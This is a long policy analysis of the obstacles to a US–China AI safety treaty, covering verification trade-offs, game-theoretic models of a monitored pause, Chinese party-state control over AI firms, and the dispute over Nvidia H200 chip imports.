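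Coe and Vaynman's account of what makes the trade-off severe can be applied to AI, though they don't discuss it. Inspections have to be more intrusive when what is being limited is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products. They are more dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place, and when the state is closed. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships. A big data centre is closer to a warship, while a trained model that fits on a few disks is closer to a cyber weapon. This is a reason to limit the hardware, although inspectors counting chips would still need to know what the chips were doing.

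China would probably find inspections more threatening than the United States would, since its government conceals more. Inspections would also expose more state secrets at a data centre the army used than at one run by a civilian company with no security role, so close links between Chinese AI firms and the military would make inspection harder for Beijing to accept. American developers also work for their armed forces, and Washington would have similar worries about Chinese inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that arises when almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. States want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian products.

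Coe and Vaynman directly challenge the liberal case. Earlier scholars had treated domestic politics as the most critical obstacle to arms control, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it is difficult only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe, so neither side accepts inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other's hawks. This is a good answer when the domestic opponents are hawks who fear cheating, but a much weaker one when they are companies that would lose money from a treaty even if everyone obeyed it. The model treats each state as a single actor with no domestic losers, which is partly why a deal always follows once inspection is safe. We therefore can't use it to determine whether an industry would have blocked the deal.

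### What officials and critics say about AI

American and Chinese officials talk about AI in terms close to Grieco's. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), published the week before the September summit, reports that Donald Trump resisted stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. He has repeatedly said the country that leads in AI "wins". The US government has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems.

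China accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026, he also wanted to keep the restrictions on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington wants to hold China back, they would expect any safety agreement with it to lock in an American lead.

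These statements are only moderate evidence for realism. A government protecting its companies would have good reason to talk about national rivalry rather than commercial interests, and the accusation about a monopoly is as much a commercial complaint as a strategic one. The officials ABC News quotes mostly argue about who would gain more, and none claims that compliance would be impossible to verify. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, was more positive. He told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should strengthen their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

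McBride and Thierer (2025) make the argument about verification more explicitly in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They accept that governments can monitor nuclear weapons, because the aim is clear and the components are scarce, expensive or bulky. For AI, they argue, inspectors would probably need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, and competition between companies and between states makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone would grant this. They add that states cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, and that if the United States accepted limits, its rivals would use the time to catch up or race ahead.

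The argument about access is the strongest part of the realist case, but it depends on what the treaty limits. Checking that a model is "safe" or "fair" would require a close look at the model and a shared definition of those words, and McBride and Thierer doubt that countries could ever agree on one. Checking the size of a training run might require much less. They also claim that states cheat, but give no example of a broken treaty. Their best evidence on access is that companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to models that had cost huge sums, which is an industry obstacle even though they cite it in an argument about rivalry.

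Some sceptics think the problem goes well beyond AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that opponents with hostile aims won't limit the capabilities they consider critical to those aims. It also complains that Washington often keeps honouring agreements long after the other side has stopped, to protect the process. If that is right, a treaty would restrain the United States more than China, so American leaders should be more reluctant than Chinese leaders to agree to one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more narrowly that both sides have to be open in principle to an agreement before anyone works out how to enforce it, and that each may hold out for a better share of the benefits.

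### Two attempts to design around the problem

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two rivals could sustain a pause in frontier AI if each could secretly resume work. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

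Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do best by breaking out while the other waited. In the main example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. If monitors would discover a cheat at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months in which to respond, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

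At the start *w* is 12 months, so *m* has to be about 0.032. That gives only a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time, which is enough to deter cheating because a country that gets caught falls back into a damaging race. In this example, critics who demand near-certain detection are asking for more than deterrence needs. But a government deciding whether to trust its survival to a treaty may not be satisfied by deterrence alone, since a country that did cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

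The agreement becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more hardware and catches up faster. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive and more expensive. Neither country will pay for monitoring that makes more than 0.0556 discoveries a month, because beyond that point the pause would be worth less to it than the race.

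| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Cooperation becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. At the original cost, a verified promise that both countries will do the same amount of safety research extends cooperation to 25.5 months, because the pause then reduces the danger more.

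The dates shouldn't be taken very seriously, since Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. With a different set of risks taken from the scenario behind the model, an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model counts the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets. If that danger were as great a burden on each country as the spending, and rose with it in the same way, the total burden would double and the main example would produce no agreement.

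Gan's results on rivals of similar strength suggest that China's progress would make a treaty harder to sustain even if Chinese companies had no political influence. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, too quickly for an agreement to work at the original monitoring cost. Putnam's argument about self-sufficient countries also implies that China would become less cooperative, but for domestic reasons, so a less cooperative China in a few years wouldn't show which theory was right.

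Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how states would leave a hypothetical agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used for training. Finke recommends a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the arrangement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

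The notice period is a compromise between keeping members in the agreement and letting them respond to a threat. Finke imagines a country outside it buying enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier facility so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice immediately could resume work before the outsider had finished. Withdrawal clauses also make joining less frightening, since a government doesn't have to commit permanently.

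For realists, an open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breakout because the other members know about it at once. But the clause gives little protection against a member that cheats. Finke assumes that members can't switch off each other's development and that the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a country's reputation. Grieco or Mearsheimer would hardly expect reputation to restrain a state that thought it was close to a decisive lead. Finke also expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for lifting the cap, whether or not the danger has passed. Domestic firms could therefore weaken an agreement that rivalry had not prevented.

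### When relative gains matter less

Two replies to Grieco appeared in 1991. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. If there are only two rivals, any relative gain for one is a relative loss for the other. But when there are many states, one that does slightly worse than its partner in a deal may still gain on all the countries that stayed out, and refusing every unequal deal would leave it behind the states that cooperate. Grieco disputed some of Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal responded with a further proof that his main result didn't depend on them.

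Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* argues that whether a state should worry about a rival's larger gain depends on how much war would destroy. The extra gain is dangerous if the rival could use it to attack successfully. If an attacker would lose far more than it could win, a state can concentrate on its own gains. Nuclear weapons should therefore make China and the United States less worried about small differences in what they get from a deal. The exception would be a technology that made it seem possible to attack successfully with few losses, and some people in both countries expect AI to do this.

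Snidal's argument is also least reassuring for the most important AI agreement, because that agreement would be between two countries. It is much more relevant to Brazil or Indonesia, which have little reason to fear that Washington would use its gains from an AI safety treaty to attack them. If those countries avoid strict commitments, concern about relative gains is unlikely to be the main reason. But as Lieshout points out, cheating is easier to notice when an agreement has few parties.

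Rivals have also cooperated when both faced the same danger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. In November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from making an accident less likely, and neither gave up much. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

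These cases are therefore weak evidence that rivals would accept a deep limit on AI, but better evidence for narrower cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues warn that even joint safety research can improve a rival's systems, expose secrets or let someone plant a back door in shared software. They conclude that verification and shared protocols may be among the safer areas for joint research. Such research could help with the realists' objection, since a state could prove more about its compliance if inspections revealed fewer of its secrets.

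Domestic politics unrelated to industry may also influence whether rivals reach an agreement. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book by Jane Vaynman, Coe's co-author, which argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. If this applies to AI, an agreement that Washington and Beijing reject today could become possible after a change of government in either country, even if the balance of power and their companies' interests stayed the same.

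## Two further explanations: state control of industry and unequal terms

The arguments about industry and rivalry both assume that what a company wants is distinct from what its government wants. In China, it is often unclear whether the two differ. If a state-funded chip maker complains about foreign inspectors, it may be protecting its trade secrets, or it may be repeating what officials want foreigners to hear. Political scientists who hold a statist view think governments have goals of their own, which aren't just the sum of what domestic groups want. Other critics, many of them in rising powers, think the main problem is that the agreements on offer are a bad deal for any country that isn't already ahead.

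### The state's own goals

Stephen Krasner made the statist case in *Defending the National Interest* (1978), a study of how US governments dealt with American companies that invested in foreign raw materials such as oil and rubber. He defined the national interest as a consistent set of goals that central decision-makers pursue. In his cases, American officials cared most about broad foreign policy aims, then about secure supplies, and least about competition and low prices.

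Krasner tested whether companies or officials controlled policy by looking at cases in which they wanted different things. In 1919, Woodrow Wilson rejected private appeals to send troops to protect American interests in Mexico. In 1966, a senior State Department official relaxed economic sanctions against Peru while Exxon still wanted strong pressure. Cases in which companies and officials agreed, such as Firestone's rubber investment in Liberia, were much less informative because most of the competing theories could explain them.

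Companies did better when the government needed something from them. In the 1920s, the US government wanted American rubber companies to invest outside British territory, but only Firestone responded. Private opponents could also win when a decision needed Congress's approval, as they did when the government tried to buy the oil company Aramco in the 1940s.

If Krasner's findings apply to China, companies there would have more influence over whether China complies with an AI treaty than over whether it signs one, because compliance requires their cooperation. But his evidence comes from the United States, and Chinese leaders have many more ways to punish a company that refuses to cooperate than American leaders do.

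### How influence passes between the party and the firm

Share ownership is a poor measure of the state's control over AI companies, although it is the most visible link between them. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, collected data on 15 companies that the government has named AI National Champions. The state's average stake was 6.17 percent. It owned no shares in ten of them, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, and its largest stake was 41.6 percent of the surveillance company Hikvision.

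Even a small state stake can come with a role in company planning. A state investment company owns 5.29 percent of the insurer Ping An, and its chairman, who is also its Party secretary, sits on the Ping An committee that advises on strategy and major investments. In other firms, the state has acquired "golden shares", which are often only about 1 percent of the equity but can carry a veto over investment plans and senior appointments. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, so an agency that regulates AI also has a say within companies it regulates.

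The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, including private companies. In the largest state-owned groups the Party has much more direct power, because its Organization Department appoints the top executives. A Party committee in a private company can pass officials' expectations to managers and the company's needs to officials. Many founders also hold seats in national political bodies. Cheng and Lim cite a finding that only five of the people who founded or controlled China's top 100 private companies had no formal ties to the party-state.

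Subsidies and government contracts give companies a reason to cooperate without being told to. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year, about $69 million, for AI research and model training. A developer that needs this money, or sells mainly to the police, would take a large risk by campaigning against Beijing's position on a treaty. The contracts can also be strict. One required the facial recognition company Yitu to hand over its custom source code and delete all government data from its systems. Cheng and Lim use this contract to challenge the belief that the state freely shares surveillance data with its suppliers, although they can't rule out informal arrangements.

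Companies also influence the state, especially by playing local governments off against each other. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had a national law on who was liable for accidents. By 2024, Baidu had more than 400 in the city. Meituan started commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and received formal approval from the aviation regulator only in 2023. At the national level, Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has submitted more than 50 proposals to the legislature. SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei help write technical standards for AI. If China joined an agreement that limited training runs, some of the restricted companies would probably help decide how officials measured those runs.

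Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), in *Beyond Ownership*, argue that the Chinese state controls private firms more than its shareholdings suggest, and state-owned firms less. At the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, for example, the majority state shareholders left management to private minority shareholders in exchange for a guaranteed minimum return. Private and state-owned companies alike succeed by cultivating officials and carrying out policies that the Party cares about.

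In their best example of weak control, the agency that owns the central state companies ordered 78 of them in March 2010 to leave the real estate market, because the government wanted to restrain house prices. By December 2012, fewer than a quarter had done so, and many of the others had expanded their property businesses. The agency also planned to merge about two dozen smaller state companies into a new holding company, but a year after its creation it had acquired only one.

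China has changed since then. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, describe a shift after the 2008 financial crisis towards a model that puts political control ahead of fast growth. The party has put more of its own people and money into companies and punishes those that cross its political "red lines". A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist national intelligence work. The property companies' defiance may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI developer could get away with today. But the number of new laws suggests that the government still can't rely on companies to obey.

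The statist view also applies outside China. ProMarket, a publication on business and politics, points out that state ownership and heavy-handed industrial policy also exist in Brazil, India and Norway. Those governments face courts and opposition parties, so a company there can usually disagree with a minister at less risk than in China.

### What an independent firm would do

A low state shareholding doesn't show that a company is independent, and neither does lobbying for something the government already wants. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to ask for rules that would speed up commercial self-driving. Beijing wanted a strong driverless car industry too, so his campaign doesn't show whether Baidu was influencing the government or following it.

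A company's objection is more convincing as evidence of independent resistance if the company keeps to it after officials have made clear that they want the opposite, and loses money or favour as a result. Timing also matters, because a company that is only repeating the official line can't object before there is one. If the government needs fines or arrests to get its way, the resistance was probably real, although it may not last much longer.

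The state-owned companies that stayed in the property market pass only part of this test. They ignored a direct order, but many of them were able to expand their property businesses, which suggests that ignoring it did them little harm. Defiance like theirs weakens a policy without necessarily changing it, so it would mostly damage China's compliance with an AI treaty. A company that persuades officials in private can change the policy itself, which could stop China from joining. Persuasion is also much harder to observe. If Chinese developers quietly talked the leadership out of a treaty, outsiders would see the same thing as if the leadership had never wanted one.

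This also makes it harder to interpret the voluntary safety commitments at Seoul, which a Chinese company signed although its government did not join the ministers' statement the next day. The company may have acted on its own, or Beijing may have approved of a signature that earned China some goodwill without obligating the state.

### Rules written by the countries in front

Officials in rising powers usually give a simpler reason for their caution, that richer countries write the rules and keep the technology. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi Jinping called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. When China launched WAICO in July 2026, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*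 (2026). Chinese ministries have also repeatedly accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, by which they mean using it as an excuse for measures, above all the chip controls, that protect the United States' commercial lead.

India's complaint is less hostile but has a similar basis. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant giving everyone access to it, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled workers, data and money are scarcest. Sorabh Bajaj, who directs a centre for digital learning at FLAME University in India, thinks access alone isn't enough. He told Outlook Business that WAICO could give developing countries useful technology without Western regulatory demands, but that indebted countries faced "severe risks of algorithmic lock-in". He wants members to insist on real technology transfers, models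 they can download and run themselves, and control over their own data.

Klein and Patrick (2024) agree in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that international talks have paid less attention to AI's benefits than to its dangers. They suggest this may be because the most prominent initiatives included too few policymakers from the Global South, where discussions tend to focus more on development. A health minister in a country with too few doctors may reasonably care more about getting a good diagnostic system than about preventing a superintelligence.

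The complaint is easiest to assess against a draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and they want the limits to last until someone can build it safely.

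The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and could admit others later. Countries that joined might receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused might face sanctions. The coalition would also control exports of AI chips and the materials and machines for making them.

An Indian official could object to almost every part of the agreement. India would have to obey the council but would have no vote on it at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the proposed limit. The agreement would let people keep using existing systems, but a developer in Bangalore could not train a new one on that scale. China, which regards US chip controls as unfair, would now support chip controls itself.

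Scher and colleagues reasonably defend their proposal by arguing that a weaker or partial ban would let someone else build superintelligence, and they admit that the proposal would give up the American technological lead. R1 is also free to download, so Indian companies could use it even if they couldn't train its equal. The unfairness is therefore mostly about who may build advanced systems and who decides, rather than who may use existing ones. China would have much less to complain about than India or Brazil, since it would share control of the agreement with the United States.

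This explanation overlaps with both earlier ones, because a side payment to companies resembles a better deal for the country, and concern about an unfair gap resembles concern about relative gains. But if unequal terms are the obstacle, we would expect a government to accept the same safety rules once it has a say in them and enough of the benefits, even if its companies still object and its rivals also gain.

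### Sharing the benefits

Klein and Patrick list four main functions of global AI governance: scientific assessment, common standards, collective security, and the broadest possible access to AI and a fair share of its benefits, particularly for low- and middle-income countries. They expect several overlapping institutions to carry out these functions, so a country could join the one that shares benefits and stay out of the one that imposes limits. Benefits can reward countries for accepting limits only if the two are tied together, as they are in the proposal by Scher and colleagues. The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries is a precedent.

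The kind of help a country receives matters as much as the amount. If it uses a model through an American or Chinese cloud service, the provider can cut off access when the country breaks the agreement. This makes the agreement's limits easier to enforce, but the provider could also cut off access over a trade dispute, which is the kind of dependence that worries Bajaj. Chips and downloadable models give the country more independence because they are hard to take back, but they also remove most of the provider's leverage and could help the country break the limits later. Training engineers, which WAICO offers, carries less of this risk, but engineers can't do much without computing power.

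A compromise might be a data centre on the recipient's territory that international inspectors monitor, with access guaranteed for as long as the country complies. The recipient would have to trust the supplying countries to keep that guarantee, which is the same commitment problem that realists describe between rivals. The arrangement would also not help a country that wanted to build its own frontier models.

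### Complaints as bargaining tactics

A government can complain about unfair terms without meaning it. Even a government that would accept the agreement as it stands has a reason to demand more first, just as a negotiator gains from exaggerating opposition at home. If a government wouldn't accept limits on any terms, blaming rich countries is more respectable than admitting that. China has a further motive, because its complaints about exclusion help it recruit members for an organisation it leads.

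The other parties can test a government's complaint about unequal terms by granting what it asks for. If it then signs, it may have been sincere or may have bargained well, but the only difference for the other parties is that they might have conceded more than they needed to. If it responds with new demands each time, fairness was probably a pretext. Nobody has yet offered a rising power a serious package of chips and voting rights in return for binding limits, so these complaints remain untested.

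Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO, which promises developing countries help with AI. This fits the idea that better terms attract members. India stayed out, although it has asked for the same kind of help. Outlook Business attributes this partly to India's tensions with China. If so, the offer of help did not outweigh that rivalry. But WAICO imposes no known limits on AI, so joining it is weak evidence of what limits Brazil or Indonesia would accept in return for help.

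### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation can be right, and some outcomes fit several of them. For example, a government might join after receiving compensation. Money for the developers that would lose from the rules supports the industry explanation, while a seat on the governing council or computing power for universities supports the complaint about terms. The statist explanation is the hardest to reject, because almost any choice could reflect what the leaders wanted. Krasner's requirement that leaders' goals be consistent makes it easier to test, because researchers must look for evidence of those goals from before the decision and in other areas of policy.

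| Situation | Domestic industry | Rivalry | State control | Unequal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms object but the state joins | Unexpected, unless the firms had no veto | Possible if the rival gains no advantage and cheating is easy to detect | Expected if the leaders want the agreement | Expected if the country gets a fair deal |
| The state stays out although no rival is involved | Expected if powerful firms would lose | Unexpected | Possible if the leaders have another goal, such as building up the industry | Expected if the country had no say or gets too little |
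| The state overrides its firms on security grounds | Unexpected | Expected | Expected | No clear prediction |
| The state joins once compensated while rivalry is unchanged | Expected if the payment reaches the firms that would lose | Unexpected, unless the payment also makes the state more secure | Possible if the payment serves the leaders' goals | Expected if the state gets the access or influence it lacked |
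| The state joins one bloc's body and refuses the other's | Expected only if the two bodies would affect its firms differently | Expected if the state is closer to one bloc or fears the other | Possible if the choice fits the leaders' foreign policy | Expected if one body offers better terms |

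## Whether Chinese AI firms can block their government

The claim that Chinese companies keep Beijing out of strict AI agreements assumes both that the companies oppose safety rules and that they can block them. Either could be true without the other. Nobody has offered China a treaty that would heavily burden its developers, so most of the evidence comes from domestic rules and a long dispute over American chips. The most useful cases are again those in which companies and officials wanted different things.

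### How companies get into the drafting

Xi Jinping sets the general direction of AI policy but doesn't seem to write the rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) attributes most of that work to mid-level officials, who rely heavily on outsiders. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main author of the early rules, has long experience of controlling online content but limited expertise in AI. Officials may consult more than a hundred experts from universities, think tanks and companies about a single regulation, and sometimes ask them to draft parts of it. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus and to other ministries before it is made public, and returns to the ministries afterwards. A company that fails to persuade the CAC can therefore try a more sympathetic ministry.

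In 2019, the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include private and state-owned companies, to study deepfakes and the algorithms that recommend news and videos. A committee of the alliance held workshops with the leading platforms and drafted a voluntary pledge and technical requirements, which roughly previewed the later binding rules. Officials also needed companies to explain the technology. At one meeting with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that the company's representatives resorted to metaphors. Officials with so little technical understanding would struggle to tell when a company was exaggerating the cost of a rule.

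Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games and film business, is the best-documented case of corporate influence. By early 2020, officials had singled out deepfakes for regulation. In May, researchers at Tencent's research institute argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for AI-generated media in general. They proposed "deep synthesis" instead and warned governments not to rush into regulation. The new term had never appeared in Chinese state media, but in January 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used it in the title of its draft rules.

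Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent had lobbied for the term or officials had adopted it on their own. It's also unclear whether Tencent gained from the change. The CAC took the report's broad definition along with its vocabulary, so the rules covered AI-written text and image enhancement as well as face swaps. Officials may have planned the wider scope anyway, but Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under regulation.

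Companies can also lose to public opinion. In September 2020, a magazine described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together had 98 percent of the food delivery market, drove couriers to run red lights to meet their deadlines. The article went viral, and the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms later required platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms. Advisers who had worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this requirement. The two companies couldn't block it, although it was vague and couriers still seem to work in harsh conditions.

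### The generative AI rules of 2023

In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots and similar systems that required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes this requirement as a potentially insurmountable hurdle. All language models make things up at times, so the rules would have banned them if read literally.

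The final version, published in July, was much less strict. Developers had to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but no longer had to guarantee it. The rules exempted systems that companies did not offer to the Chinese public. They also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced forbidden content.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese scholars and major technology companies objected to the draft. The scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, many of which appeared in the final text. The companies quietly lobbied for similar changes, particularly Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft came out.

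This is the clearest case of companies helping to weaken a Chinese AI rule, but the government had its own reasons to relax it. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and new American export controls seemed to threaten their supply of chips. The economy had grown by only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, signed the final rules directly after the CAC, a sign that officials responsible for growth had gained influence. So Baidu was asking for something powerful officials already had reason to want. Singer and Sheehan don't try to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the economy, which may not be possible.

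The companies didn't get everything they wanted. The final rules were still burdensome, and the Party kept the controls it cared about most, those on political content.

In 2023, Sheehan expected China to release a general AI law in the years ahead, but Singer and Sheehan reported in July 2025 that the government had delayed it in favour of smaller changes to existing rules. They attribute the delay to the same wish for growth and don't mention a corporate campaign against the law. The legal scholar Angela Zhang makes a broader version of this argument in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She thinks Chinese AI rules give the public little protection and serve mainly to signal official support for the industry. If she is right, companies rarely need to defeat the regulators, because the regulators already want them to grow, and an outsider could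 easily mistake this support for corporate power.

### Favours from local governments

Chinese officials are more likely to be promoted if their city or province grows and attracts advanced technology, so they have a reason to help local companies. Cheng and Lim give the example of the online retailer JD.com, which signed a cooperation agreement with Shaanxi province in 2015. In 2017, Shaanxi let the company test delivery drones across the province, well before it had national approval. The national aviation regulator turned this provincial support into national policy in 2018, when it made JD.com the leader of an official pilot project there.

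Companies work to keep receiving such favours. Cheng and Lim cite a study of Chinese firms between 2007 and 2018, which found that the firms spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed, presumably to get on good terms with the new leaders.

The JD.com case is good evidence that companies can act before national rules exist, but weak evidence that they can resist those rules. JD.com avoided national rules by acting before Beijing had made them, and Beijing wanted drones too. A provincial government is also a poor ally against a treaty, since it has no formal say in whether China signs one.

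### When the leadership overrides companies

Ant Group, the financial affiliate of Alibaba, planned to list its shares in November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, more than any company had raised in a listing before. In late October, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. The regulators halted the listing two days before trading was due to begin.

A wider crackdown followed. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, investigated the taxi company Didi immediately after its American listing, and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars. Alibaba and Ant were wealthy and popular but had no veto, and their treatment shows that even enormous losses to a company won't necessarily stop the government. It doesn't show that Beijing will ruin a company on a whim, because officials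 had a plausible case against Ant, whose lending they considered risky.

Singer and Sheehan think that Beijing alternates between control and growth. It tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is doing well, as in 2021, when output grew by 8.4 percent. When it feels weak, it gives companies more freedom, as it did after ChatGPT's release. On this account, companies have influence mainly when the leadership needs them, which resembles what Krasner found in the United States. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 made the next phase harder to predict, because China's AI companies looked strong while its economy remained weak.

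DeepSeek soon came under closer supervision. According to reports that Singer and Sheehan cite, authorities in its home province, Zhejiang, began screening potential investors before they could meet its managers and told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. DeepSeek's growing importance to Beijing seems to have reduced its independence.

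Developers also accept heavy registration requirements. If a service could influence public opinion, its developer must file details with the CAC, including the algorithm's training datasets and a security assessment. Officially, registration is not a licence, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the system as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI. Companies registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

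Chinese developers already show their government a lot before they release a product, so a treaty that required licences for large models would change less for them than for American developers, whose government still asks only for voluntary testing. Foreign inspectors would be new, and probably much less welcome. Companies reportedly resisted even the Chinese government when its National Data Administration tried to inventory corporate data, because they wanted to protect a valuable asset.

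### The fight over Nvidia's chips

The dispute over Nvidia's chips is probably the best test of whether Chinese AI companies can prevail over their government, because their orders showed that they wanted the chips. It began with the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. In the summer of 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws, and officials urged Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

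In December 2025, Washington then approved the sale of the H200, which has about six times the performance of the H20, to selected Chinese customers. Chinese companies ordered more than two million, far more than Nvidia had in stock, but Chinese customs refused to let the chips in. MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026) reported on 29 January that Beijing had relented and approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

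By the time Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, Nvidia still hadn't delivered any H200 chips to China. The United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies had pulled back after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which cites Reuters. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

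*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese academic account from Fudan University, puts more of the blame on Washington. Under the American rules, the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering. Agreeing to these terms could also have looked like accepting American authority over China's supply chain. But the account also mentions Beijing's reluctance to build critical infrastructure on foreign suppliers it doesn't trust, so Trump may have been partly right.

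In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts this at less than half of what the companies had asked for. Analysts consulted for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the permission as temporary relief for companies short of computing power for training, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

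The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and each import needed its own licence. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the companies were allowed to buy the chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

Some of China's richest companies waited about eight months for a product that was central to their business and that the United States was willing to sell them, then got only part of what they wanted. This is fairly strong evidence that they lack a veto. The case also resembles a treaty decision more than the domestic rules do, because it concerned dependence on a rival, and the leadership put security and self-reliance ahead of the companies' immediate needs.

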